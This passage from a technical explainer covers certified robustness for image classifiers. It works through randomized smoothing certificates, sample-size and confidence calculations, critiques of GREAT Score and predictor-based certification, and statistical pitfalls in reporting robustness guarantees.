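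Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified without more information. For any change longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same hit rate at x whose smoothed version changes its answer. For a particular network, however, R can be far smaller than the true radius. In the one-number example, the hit rate at 0 is 54%, so R is only 0.1. But g returns "bright" for every input, because at any other point even more of the noisy copies land outside the interval.

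With more than two classes, the radius also depends on the probability p_B of the runner-up:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If the top class has 60% and the runner-up 10%, R is 0.77σ. The standard procedure assigns all the remaining 40% to the runner-up rather than estimating p_B, so R falls to 0.25σ. Cohen and colleagues found that a single runner-up usually takes most of the remainder, so this simplification tends to reduce R only slightly.

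### The certification procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a program called CERTIFY.

1. Run the base classifier on a small sample of noisy copies, typically 100, and choose the most frequent class.
2. Draw a fresh, much larger sample, typically 100,000, and count how often the base classifier returns the chosen class.
3. Compute the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit for the hit rate at confidence 1 − δ.
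4. If the limit is above one half, report the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

The fresh sample is necessary because the winner of a vote may be ahead partly by luck. Suppose two classes each have a true probability of exactly one half. If the program chose the winner and bounded its hit rate on the same sample, either class could produce a false certificate, so the chance of getting a false certificate could be as high as 2δ. With separate samples, if step 1 chooses the wrong class, that class has a true probability of at most one half, and the program abstains with probability at least 1 − δ.

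Suppose σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, δ is 0.001, and 99% of the noisy copies receive the chosen class. Inserting 99% into the formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.163. This radius is not guaranteed, because the true hit rate may be lower than the observed one. The table shows the certified radius for different sample sizes at the same observed hit rate.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on the hit rate | Certified radius | Radius if all copies agree |
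|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.1% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 97.6% | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 98.65% | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 98.90% | 1.145 | 1.91 |

With 100,000 copies, the guarantee costs less than 2% of the radius. A hundredth of the work still gives 86% of the full result.

The last column gives the largest radius that n copies can certify. If all n copies agree, the lower limit on the hit rate is δ^(1/n), so no input can receive a radius above σΦ⁻¹(δ^(1/n)). For n = 100,000 this maximum is 3.81σ, even for a model that returns the same class for every possible input. It grows very slowly with n, since a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies that all agree, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Adding noise raises the maximum much faster than adding samples, but it also makes the images harder to recognise.

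### Prediction and abstention

A deployed system has to estimate which class g would return, even when it doesn't compute a radius. Cohen and colleagues use a second program, PREDICT, for this. It compares the counts of the two most frequent classes and abstains if they could plausibly come from a fair coin. With 100 copies, two classes and δ = 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67 votes for PREDICT to return it. PREDICT returns a class other than g's with probability at most δ.

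On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies of each, 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on images that g would have misclassified.

An attacker can exploit abstention by moving an input to just inside the certified radius, where class A may have only slightly more than half of the votes. The smoothed classifier g still returns the right class there, but PREDICT will usually abstain because its samples rarely show clearly which class leads. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which class A keeps a clear lead. A car that must respond to every frame needs that lead, or a safe action for when PREDICT abstains.

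### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the procedure classifies correctly and certifies at a radius of at least r. With sampling, the reported figure is approximate, because each certificate can be false with probability up to δ.

Certified accuracy can mislead when reported alone. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* points out that a constant classifier has a valid certificate at every radius for each input it gets right. If 95% of the scans in a medical test set are healthy, a model that always returns "healthy" has a certified accuracy of 95%. A report should also give the standard accuracy and, when the classes are this imbalanced, the accuracy on each class.

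Smoothing works only if the base classifier recognises noisy images, and a network trained on clean photographs generally doesn't. Cohen and colleagues add noise to the training images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply without this step. A newer approach uses a diffusion model, a network trained to reconstruct images from noise, to remove the noise before classification. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier.

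The denoiser's errors grow with σ. Its output equals the clean image plus σ times the difference between the true and estimated noise, so the output can be far from anything in the classifier's training data. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues search for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising, then train the classifier on the resulting images. The search resembles PGD, usually with a single step. The table compares their ImageNet results with the 2019 results and gives the standard accuracy of the same smoothed classifier in brackets.

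| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

The 2019 paper's summary table lists σ = 0.5 for the radius of 2.0, but this must be a misprint, because the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 1.91. The paper's full results give 19% at a radius of 2.0 for σ = 1.0.

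Both papers use the same theorem, which gives the largest possible radius for a given hit rate. The improvement therefore comes from base classifiers that handle noise better. Cohen and colleagues used a 50-layer network, whereas Hedayatnia and colleagues combined an 87-million-parameter classifier with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model.

Hedayatnia and colleagues describe their results as the state of the art, but they certified only 100 ImageNet images. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 74 successes out of 100 is about 64% to 82%, so their six-point lead over an earlier diffusion method at radius 0.5 could be partly luck. They tested 500 images on CIFAR-10, where they lead at radius 1.0, with 46.6% against 22% for the 2019 method. At radius 0.25, SmoothAdv, a training method also from 2019, is still ahead, with 74.9% against their 69.6%.

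Other recent work changes how the noise is removed. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) denoises each image in 20 steps instead of one, so it runs the diffusion model many more times per noisy copy. Several papers from 2026 propose ways to reduce the computation needed for certification.

### Which model does the certificate cover?

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, emphasises that smoothing replaces the model with a new one and certifies the replacement. In the one-number example, g has a certificate for "bright" at 0, where f returns "dark". A manufacturer who certifies g but installs f has no guarantee.

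The reply is to deploy the smoothed classifier g, which usually lowers standard accuracy because the noise hides fine details. In the 2019 ImageNet results, standard accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. The diffusion method reduces this loss but does not remove it, with standard accuracy of 79% at the lower noise level and 68% at the higher one.

### Cost and the remaining chance of error

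Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying the full test set of 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours. Classifying an image is much faster because 100 copies are usually enough. It took 0.15 seconds per image, which is still too slow to keep up with a camera that records 30 frames per second, though newer hardware is faster.

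An engineer can draw fewer copies for easy inputs without giving up the guarantee. But if she keeps checking the count and stops when she likes the result, the Clopper–Pearson limit is no longer valid. Voracek (2024) uses confidence sequences, which are limits that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so the engineer may stop at any time. The reduction can be modest. In tests by Park and colleagues on CIFAR-10, two adaptive sampling methods needed 5,883 and 7,281 copies on average instead of 10,000.

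*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that sampling can certify an input that isn't robust. The paper calls even a 0.1% chance of this unacceptable for security-critical uses and says that lowering the chance requires far more samples. It proposes networks that have up to billions of parameters and deterministic certificates based on a Lipschitz constant.

For ordinary inputs, choosing a much smaller δ usually reduces the radius only slightly. In the worked example with 100,000 copies, lowering δ from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the radius from 1.145 to 1.128. The reduction is larger for inputs near the ceiling, which drops from 3.81σ to 3.53σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depends little on δ. But δ can never reach zero, so someone who needs absolute certainty about a network's mathematical behaviour has to use a deterministic method and accept its restrictions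 on the network.

Those restrictions can reduce accuracy. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a deterministic method by Wong and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Even with the same small network design, smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii, and with a larger network its certified accuracy was higher at every radius. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the deterministic method's training, which forces many of the network's weights to zero.

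### High dimensions and other norms

The formula for R doesn't contain the number of pixels, but this holds only for the ℓ2 norm. Changing each of d pixel values by up to s gives a change with an ℓ2 size of up to s√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.009, or 2.3 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.66 steps.

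Attack benchmarks often let each pixel change by up to 8 steps. Covering such changes in the large photograph would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, that radius would require σ = 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range, and the noise would hide the photograph. Other kinds of noise work for some other norms, but not for ℓ∞ in high dimensions. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) note that the certified radius for ℓ∞ and related norms shrinks as the input grows. They cite Blum and colleagues (2020), who argue that random smoothing may be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images.

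Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images also tolerate more noise. Suppose a smoothed classifier handles images of 112 by 112 pixels. To handle 224 by 224, an engineer can average each two-by-two block of pixels and pass the result to the same base classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation, so she can use twice the noise, which doubles the ℓ2 radius. The square root of the number of pixels also doubles, so higher resolution alone leaves the ℓ∞ radius unchanged.

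### Replacing the samples with a predictor

Sampling takes up most of the certification time, so several groups have tried to predict the hit rate from a single evaluation of the clean image. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the usual sampling on the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a second network to predict the resulting vote counts. This cut certification time from 11.5 seconds per image to about 0.02. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 42.3%, compared with 43.1% from sampling.

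The averages are close, but the errors on some individual images are large. The predicted radius exceeded the sampled one on 19% to 23% of the test images, by an average of 27% to 37%. A prediction above the sampled radius can still be correct, because the sampled radius is deliberately cautious. But with 100,000 copies, this caution usually lowers the radius by only 1% or 2%, far less than the average excess.

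The program inserts the predicted counts into the Clopper–Pearson formula as if they came from real noisy copies. Suppose the true hit rate is 99% and the predictor returns 99.9%. The program treats this as 99,900 hits in 100,000, computes a lower limit of 99.87% and, at σ = 0.5, reports a radius of 1.50, although the theorem supports only 1.16. The formula allows for chance variation in sampling, but the program takes no samples here, and the formula doesn't allow for errors in the prediction. Bhardwaj and colleagues concede that their method needs a stronger mathematical foundation.

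Instead of using a trained predictor, Lin and colleagues approximate the inner layers of the network by a linear function around the image, calculate how noise would spread the class scores, and fit a probability distribution to the result. They then draw samples from this distribution, which is much faster than running the network, and apply the Clopper–Pearson formula to them. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi.

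They say the method preserves the formal guarantee, but the formula covers only the error from drawing finitely many samples from the fitted distribution. A certificate for the real network also needs a proven bound on the difference between the fitted distribution and the network's answers under noise. On the flat steps of Goodfellow's staircase, for instance, the linear approximation predicts that input noise has no effect on the scores, even if the noise often moves the input across a jump in the real network's scores.

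Park and colleagues restore a guarantee to the learned predictor, though a weaker one. They set aside calibration images, sample them in the usual way, and measure how far the predictor overstates the hit rate on each. They find an offset large enough to correct a chosen share of these errors and subtract it from every future prediction. By the theory of conformal prediction, the corrected value is a valid lower limit for a new image with at least a chosen probability, if that image comes from the same source as the calibration images.

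In the main experiments, that probability is only 75%, compared with the usual 99.9%. With the same 25% failure allowance for the sampling method, the two methods' shares of images classified correctly and certified at any positive radius differed by at most 0.84 percentage points. Higher confidence generally requires a larger offset, which limits every radius. With an offset of 0.05, even a predicted hit rate of 100% would yield a radius of at most 1.64σ. The prediction method also needs many training images with sampled vote counts, so it takes less total computation than full sampling only after about 50,000 to 100,000 uses.

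Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the inputs change after calibration, and they suggest monitoring or recalibration. An attacker poses a harder problem because the calibrated predictor's guarantee is an average over inputs like those in the calibration set, and an attacker can search for inputs on which the predictor greatly overestimates robustness. Sampling with fresh noise, by contrast, gives a valid certificate at any input, including one that an attacker has already altered.

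## What does an error bound on an average score cover?

A certified radius applies to one input, but someone choosing between two models usually wants a single number for each. That number usually comes from running a check, either a proof or an attack, on each of many inputs and averaging the results. If the inputs are drawn independently, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between this average and the average over infinitely many draws. The average can still be far from the model's robustness in real use, for two reasons that more samples don't remove.

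### Three parts of the error

Suppose an engineer wants the average ℓ2 minimum distortion of the four-pixel classifier, counting a misclassified image as zero. Her reference distribution consists of five equally likely images, A to E, with minimum distortions of 6, 1, 15, 4 and 0. The true average, which she doesn't know, is therefore 5.2. As her check, she uses the attack that alters a single pixel, which needs changes of 12, 2, 30, 8 and 0, or 10.4 on average. Her sample of 100 images happens to give an average of 10.9. In real use, 60% of the images are like B and 10% are like each of the others, so the average minimum distortion there is 3.1.

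| Quantity | Value | Excess over the next row |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack, average over the sample | 10.9 | 0.5 (sampling error) |
| One-pixel attack, average over the reference distribution | 10.4 | 5.2 (error of the per-input check) |
| Minimum distortion, average over the reference distribution | 5.2 | 2.1 (gap between reference distribution and real use) |
| Minimum distortion, average in real use | 3.1 | |

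The estimate is 7.8 too high, and a theorem about sample means covers only 0.5 of that 7.8. For values between 0 and 30, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±4.1 at 95% confidence, so the engineer can report a range from 6.8 to 15.0. The range contains 10.4 but neither 5.2 nor 3.1. A million images would shrink the margin to ±0.04, but she would still be estimating the wrong quantity.

The direction of the check's error is often known. An attack can only overestimate the minimum distortion, so the upper end of the engineer's range is a valid upper limit on the true average over the reference distribution, but the lower end is not a valid lower limit. With a sound verifier, only the lower end is valid, because the verifier can only underestimate the minimum distortion. A score like CLEVER can err in either direction, so neither end is a valid limit.

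### Sampling error in benchmark scores

The robust accuracies on RobustBench are also averages, listed without error bars. The top CIFAR-10 model mentioned earlier scored 71.07%. If we treat the 10,000 test images as independent draws from a larger population of such photographs, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 70.2% to 72.0%. Only the upper limit applies to the true robust accuracy, because AutoAttack may have missed adversarial examples.

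An engineer who has both a verifier and an attack can get a valid interval for robust accuracy by using the verifier for the lower end and the attack for the upper end. Maleki and Adibi's two verifiers proved 36% of the images robust, and 48% survived attack. If the test set had contained 1,000 images, the lower limit for the first figure would be 33% and the upper limit for the second 51%, each with a 2.5% chance of error. The true robust accuracy would then lie between 33% and 51% at 95% confidence. Undecided images account for 12 of those 18 points, so better proofs would narrow the interval more than a larger test set would.

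Testing two models on the same images allows a more precise comparison than their separate intervals suggest. Suppose model X scores half a percentage point higher than model Y on 10,000 images because X alone survives on 250 images and Y alone on 200. The separate intervals overlap heavily. But if the models were equally robust, each of these 450 images would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

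Small differences also make rankings unstable. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) drew 10,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images at random, ranked the RobustBench models on them with AutoAttack, and repeated this 100 times. The rank correlation with the ranking on all 50,000 images was 0.907 ± 0.026, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Changing r had a smaller effect. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the rankings at ℓ2 sizes r = 0.3 and r = 0.7 had a correlation of 0.95.

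### How GREAT Score works

GREAT Score is meant to replace the fixed test set with an unlimited supply of images from a generative model, a network that turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector z, into a new image. The entries of z are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

1. Choose a class at random, draw z, and generate an image of that class.
2. Run the classifier on the image and convert its logits to outputs between 0 and 1.
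3. Subtract the highest output of any other class from the output of the correct class. If the result is negative, replace it with zero.
4. Multiply by √(π/2), which is about 1.253, to get the image's local score.
5. Average the local scores of all the images.

If the correct class has an output of 0.70 and the runner-up 0.30, the local score is 0.50. No local score can exceed 1.253.

The method requires only one run of the classifier per image and no gradients. On CIFAR-10 models it took 0.007 to 0.038 seconds per image, compared with 3.6 to 61 seconds for AutoAttack. It also works on online services that return only class probabilities.

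Li and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that the expected score is a certified lower bound on the average ℓ2 minimum distortion over the generated images, so it concerns the error of the per-input check. Their Theorem 2 concerns only the sampling error.

### What 500 images can resolve

According to Theorem 2, the sample mean is within ε of the expected score with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ 32e · ln(2/δ)/ε²,

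where e is 2.718. The experiments used 500 images. With δ = 0.05, the theorem then gives ε = 0.80. The published scores of the 17 CIFAR-10 models run from 0.112 to 0.583, so the theorem can't separate even the best from the worst. The true margin is wider still, because the proof leaves out the factor √(π/2). Putting it back gives ±1.00, on a scale that ends at 1.253.

The theorem is valid apart from this mistake, but very loose. Hoeffding's inequality for values between 0 and 1.253 gives a margin of ±0.076 from the same 500 images. Reducing the margin to ±0.05 requires 1,159 images with Hoeffding's inequality and about 201,600 with the corrected Theorem 2.

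Ranking 17 models requires all 17 error bounds to hold at once. If δ is split equally among them, the Hoeffding margin grows to ±0.101, and two models are clearly separated only if their scores differ by more than 0.202. This is true of 63 of the 136 pairs. The five models with scores of 0.507 or more are reliably above the eight with 0.275 or less, but no model is reliably above the one directly below it. A paired comparison, which uses the difference between two models on each image, might separate more pairs, but it requires each model's score on each image.

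The five ImageNet models show the same problem. Their ranking by GREAT Score has a correlation of 0.8 with the RobustBench ranking. Two of the positions depend on differences of 0.006 and 0.002, which are far too small to resolve with 500 images.

### Is the score a lower bound on the minimum distortion?

A simple test shows that Theorem 1 can't be true as stated. If it were true, GREAT Score would be much more valuable than CLEVER, because the check would err only on the safe side. The test does not come from the published literature, so readers may want to verify each step.

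As in the cross-entropy example, multiplying all logits by a positive number t leaves every decision and every minimum distortion unchanged. But it changes the outputs, which lie between 0 and 1, and therefore the score. In the four-pixel example, image B's total exceeds the threshold by 2. Its minimum distortion is 1/255, or 0.0039, on the brightness scale from 0 to 1 that Theorem 1 assumes. Suppose the logit for "bright" exceeds the logit for "dark" by t times this margin, or 2t, and softmax converts both logits to probabilities.

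| t | Output for "bright" | Local score | Minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5005 | 0.0013 | 0.0039 |
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.125 | 0.0039 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.954 | 0.0039 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.253 | 0.0039 |

At t = 1, the score is more than 240 times the true value. Theorem 1 sets no conditions on the generative model, so we can choose one that returns image B for every z. The expected score is then 0.954 and the average minimum distortion is 0.0039, which contradicts the theorem. A changing score alone would not refute it, since two valid lower bounds on the same quantity can differ.

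The mistake is in the last part of the proof. The proof relies on a correct lemma, closely related to the theory of randomized smoothing. The lemma applies to any function h with values between 0 and 1, averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 added to its input. Shifting the input by a distance s changes this average by at most √(2/π) · s, or about 0.80s. Li and colleagues apply the lemma to the function that turns a latent vector into an image and then into the classifier's margin. The Gaussian noise here is the latent vector z itself, so the lemma limits how much the average margin changes when every latent vector shifts by the same amount. But the next line of the proof adds the shift to the finished image, which the lemma does not cover.

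For the generator that always returns image B, shifting z changes nothing, as the lemma allows, but shifting the image by 0.0039 reduces the margin from 0.76 to zero. The inequality in the proof permits a fall of only 0.003. Even a correct version of that inequality would not be enough, because it describes one change applied to all images, whereas an attacker chooses a different change for each.

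The proof shows that the average margin, with negative margins counted as zero, falls by at most 0.80 for each unit of shift in the latent vectors. This bound applies to the generator and classifier together and puts no limit on changes to pixels.

### Why the experiments did not reveal this

Li and colleagues support Theorem 1 with comparisons against the Carlini–Wagner attack. On 20 generated images, every local score was below the distortion the attack needed. For all 17 models, the average score was below the attack's average distortion, which ranged from 1.084 to 1.943.

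These results are consistent with the theorem but test it only weakly. The experiments left out every model with zero robust accuracy on RobustBench, the models for which a score that can reach 1.253 is most likely to be too high. In the CLEVER experiments, the attack needed an average change of only 0.262 to reach the runner-up class on a simple CIFAR-10 network. A network like that would violate Theorem 1 if its average margin between outputs exceeded 0.21, and confident networks usually have much larger margins.

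Li and colleagues also rescale in the paper itself, which they call calibration. They divide the logits or outputs by a constant, called the temperature, and choose the value for which the ranking of the models best matches the ranking by attack distortion. This raised the range of scores from 0.112–0.583 to 0.909–1.216. One model's score rose from 0.124 to 1.116, although its decisions stayed the same.

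The ranking depends just as much on how the logits are converted. Even with the best temperature for each of four conversions, the rank correlation with RobustBench was −0.50, −0.25, 0.71 and 0.90, and the last conversion became the default. The high agreement therefore comes from using attack results to choose the conversion and temperature, so the calibrated score is no longer independent of attacks.

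The uncalibrated score is still useful for quick comparisons within one model, because the conversion is the same throughout. Li and colleagues tested six online services that classify faces by gender, using 500 generated faces for each group. All six scored lower on faces with glasses. DeepFace scored 0.763 with glasses and 0.969 without, a difference too large to be explained by sampling error. An attack on DeepFace showed the same pattern, leaving 65.8% of the faces with glasses correctly classified and 89.0% of those without. Comparing different services is riskier, since a vendor could raise its score just by reporting more extreme probabilities.

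### Generated images are easier than real ones

The same experiments roughly measure the gap between a reference distribution and real images, because Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the generated images and also list the RobustBench results on the real test set, with the same disturbance limit. All 17 models scored higher on the generated images, by 4.9 to 14.2 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. With 500 images, the sampling error of one score is only about three or four points, so the generated images must be easier to classify under attack.

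GREAT Score shows the same tendency. It was lower on 500 real test images than on generated images for 15 of the 17 models, and the same for the other two. The largest drop, from 0.583 to 0.489, was for the model that scored highest on generated images. Another model scored higher than it on the real images.

A better generative model would narrow this gap, but no bound on sampling error can measure it. Li and colleagues cite theorems showing that some generative models approach the true distribution under certain conditions. To use such a theorem, an engineer would have to show that her model meets those conditions and how close it is to the true distribution.

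### Guarantees for a share of inputs

The average can be high even when many inputs are fragile. In the first example, image C alone contributes 3 of the average of 5.2, while B and E tolerate almost no change or are already wrong. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the share of inputs whose robustness is below a chosen size r.

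The engineer can restrict the claim to predictions in which the classifier is confident. Prediction confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen class, and is unrelated to the confidence level 1 − δ. For each sampled image, the engineer records the prediction confidence and the robustness value from a per-input check. She might then want to claim that predictions with at least 90% confidence tolerate disturbances up to 0.02. Any image that meets the 90% threshold but has a robustness value below 0.02 is a counterexample.

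If she fixes both thresholds before drawing the sample, the zero-failure calculation applies again. Let q be the largest share of counterexamples she accepts. With q = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, she needs a sample of 459 images, none of which is a counterexample.

If she looks at the data first and then picks thresholds that happen to have no counterexamples, the calculation no longer applies. The guarantee then has to hold for all pairs of thresholds at once. Blohm and colleagues use a tool from geometry called an ε-net, where ε corresponds to q here. Every pair of thresholds defines a region of counterexamples. A sample is a net if it contains at least one point from every region whose probability is q or more. So if the sample is a net, any region that contains none of its points has a probability below q.

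A random sample of size n is a net with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ (2/(q ln 2)) · (ln(1/δ) + d ln(2n) − ln(1 − e^(−nq/8))).

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. For two thresholds, d is 2, whatever the number of pixels, classes or parameters. Since n appears on both sides, finding the smallest n that works requires a numerical search. For q = δ = 0.01, the smallest n is about 6,820, almost fifteen times the 459 for fixed thresholds.

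An engineer can avoid needing most of these extra images by listing 100 possible levels of prediction confidence in advance and giving each a hundredth of δ. She then needs only 917 images, and can still choose r for each level afterwards, as the smallest robustness value observed at that level or above.

The published theorem covers only confident predictions, so its bound is q divided by a lower limit on the share of predictions that are confident. In the larger experiments, q was 0.0001 and this share was at least 1%. A sample of 989,534 images therefore proves that fewer than 1% of the confident predictions are counterexamples.

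### If the check is an attack

The theorem of Blohm and colleagues works with any per-input check, but its meaning depends on the check used. They tried PGD with many small steps, which gives the distance to the first adversarial example it finds, and auto_LiRPA, a program that propagates ranges through the network and gives a sound lower bound on the minimum distortion.

The guarantee covers the true minimum distortion if auto_LiRPA is used. With PGD, it means only that this particular attack finds no adversarial example closer than r for at least 99% of confident predictions. A model with masked gradients, such as Adversarial Interpolation, can easily pass such a test, and even a million samples would not reveal that it isn't robust.

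A sound check takes more time and gives weaker guarantees for the same effort. For the auto_LiRPA runs, Blohm and colleagues reduced the sample to 31,635 images and allowed counterexamples for up to 5% of confident predictions. The check took about four hours on a digit classifier with 1.7 million parameters. They used only PGD on the CIFAR-10 networks, including the largest, which has 9.5 million parameters.

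The procedure was run 230 times on 40 networks, and each result was compared with 10,000 test images. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs. In the other 19, or 8%, they were not, although δ was 1%. The violations were small. In the worst case, the observed share of counterexamples was 1.7% instead of 1%.

Many violations came from the same few splits of the data, so Blohm and colleagues suspect that a difference between the sampled and real images caused them. Nobody has a million new photographs for CIFAR-10, so they added Gaussian noise to images held back from training. Each network has only 10,000 of these images, so each image appears about 99 times with different noise. Strictly, the guarantee covers only further noisy copies of those 10,000 images.

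Another of their theorems allows for such a gap if its size is known. Let Λ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. The limit on the share of counterexamples then rises from q/s to (q + Λ)/(s − Λ), where s is the lower limit on the share of confident predictions. With q = 0.0001 and s = 0.01, a Λ of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and a Λ of 0.005 raises it above 100%, which makes it useless. Measuring Λ that accurately for photographs is not realistic.

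### The robustness margin

In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues fix an acceptable share q of fragile inputs, such as 5%, instead of a disturbance size. They then look for the largest disturbance size that all other correctly classified inputs tolerate. This robustness margin is the q-quantile of the per-input values whose full distribution Bosman and colleagues had proposed to report.

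To estimate the margin, they find each image's value with a complete verifier, using a binary search over disturbance sizes, and sort the results. The number of sampled images that fall below the true margin follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and q, which determines which positions in the sorted list are likely to lie on either side of the margin. With 200 images and q = 5%, the interval from the fifth smallest value to the seventeenth contains the true margin with 95% probability, however the values are distributed.

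The formula fails for small samples. With 20 images, it gives an interval from the smallest value to the fourth smallest, supposedly at 95% confidence. The actual confidence is only 63%, mainly because there is a 36% chance that all 20 images tolerate more than the true margin, which makes the whole interval too high. Using the smallest value as a valid lower limit at 95% confidence requires at least 59 images.

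Kielhöfer and colleagues also propose a method that assumes the logarithms of the values follow a normal distribution. On three digit classifiers, it needed about 100 images to show reliably which of two networks had the larger margin, while the sorted list needed 200. The assumption comes from Bosman and colleagues, who found that 11 of 12 digit classifiers were consistent with it, but that it did not hold for most networks trained on adversarial examples, the kind a safety engineer is most likely to consider. As with CLEVER, the fit matters most in the tail, where there are few data points to check it.

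The two methods share some limitations. Kielhöfer and colleagues leave out misclassified images, so a network that is often wrong can still have a large margin, and a report should also give its accuracy. They also suggest adding images until the intervals of two networks no longer overlap, which requires intervals that stay valid under repeated checking. The verifier also has to finish, and Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification needed too much computation to produce dependable distributions for the convolutional networks they tested on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs.

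### Random inputs with random disturbances

An engineer can avoid the error of the per-input check by considering random disturbances instead of the worst one. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) argue that existing guarantees of this kind have become hard to interpret. A typical one gives a probability that the local failure probability is below some tolerance, and a further probability that this statement is correct. Each layer has a parameter that someone must choose and justify.

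They propose a single measure, tower robustness, based on hypothesis testing. It is named after the tower law, by which the average local failure probability equals the overall probability that the model errs on a random input with a random disturbance. For images A to E under noise with σ = 3, this overall probability is the 26.5% calculated at the beginning.

By the tower law, an engineer can estimate the overall failure probability by drawing one image and one disturbance per test, running the model once, and recording whether the answer is right. This requires no attack or verifier, so the only errors left are sampling error and the gap between the reference distribution and real use. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the zero-failure calculation puts the overall failure probability below 0.3% at 95% confidence.

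An error bound on the average gives little information about any particular image. An average failure probability of 0.3% could mean that every image fails on 0.3% of disturbances, or that 0.3% of images fail on all of them. By Markov's inequality, at most 3% of images can fail on 10% or more of disturbances when the average is 0.3%.

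## Which assumptions can void the guarantee?

The theorems behind these error bounds apply only if the engineer makes one claim, fixes her plan before she sees any data, draws independent samples from the right distribution, and tests exactly the model she will install. If any of these conditions fails, the true chance of a false report can be far above δ, and the report usually looks the same as a valid one.

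### Many certificates at once

A smoothing certificate with δ = 0.001 is false in at most one run in a thousand. If an engineer certifies 10,000 inputs this way, up to 10 certificates may be false on average. With fresh noise for each input, the chance of at least one false certificate can exceed 99.99%. The output doesn't show which ones are false. A reader should be suspicious if a report states δ for each input but makes a claim about the whole list, such as "all of these images are safe".

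The union bound repairs this. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the engineer can divide δ by the number of certificates. For 10,000 inputs, each certificate gets 0.001/10,000 = 10⁻⁷. If all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the lower limit on the hit rate is δ^(1/100,000), which gives

- 1 − 0.000069 for δ = 10⁻³, and a radius of 3.81σ;
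- 1 − 0.000161 for δ = 10⁻⁷, and a radius of 3.60σ.

Guaranteeing all 10,000 inputs together therefore shrinks the radius by less than 6%. The engineer would need about 233,000 copies per input to get back to 3.81σ. The loss is smaller for less extreme hit rates. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and 99% agreement, the radius falls from 1.145 to 1.133.

The union bound also holds when the errors are not independent. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, point out that a laboratory can save time by drawing 100,000 noise vectors once and reusing them for every image. The average number of false certificates is still at most 10, but most runs may have none and a few may have a great many. Reuse is safe only if whoever chose the images did not know the noise.

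Certified accuracy needs a smaller correction, because a few false certificates barely change an average. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the procedure certifies a share A of N test images, the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

(A − δ − √(2δ(1 − δ) ln(1/ρ)/N) − ln(1/ρ)/(3N)) / (1 − δ)

with probability 1 − ρ. For A = 49%, N = 500 and δ = ρ = 0.001, this gives 48.0%. Cohen and colleagues consider the difference negligible and report the uncorrected figures. Their proof assumes independent errors, so it does not cover reused noise.

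### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose an engineer wants to show at 95% confidence that a model's failure probability p is below 0.003, but p is exactly 0.003, so the claim is false. If she plans 1,000 tests and makes the claim only if there are no failures, she will make it 5% of the time.

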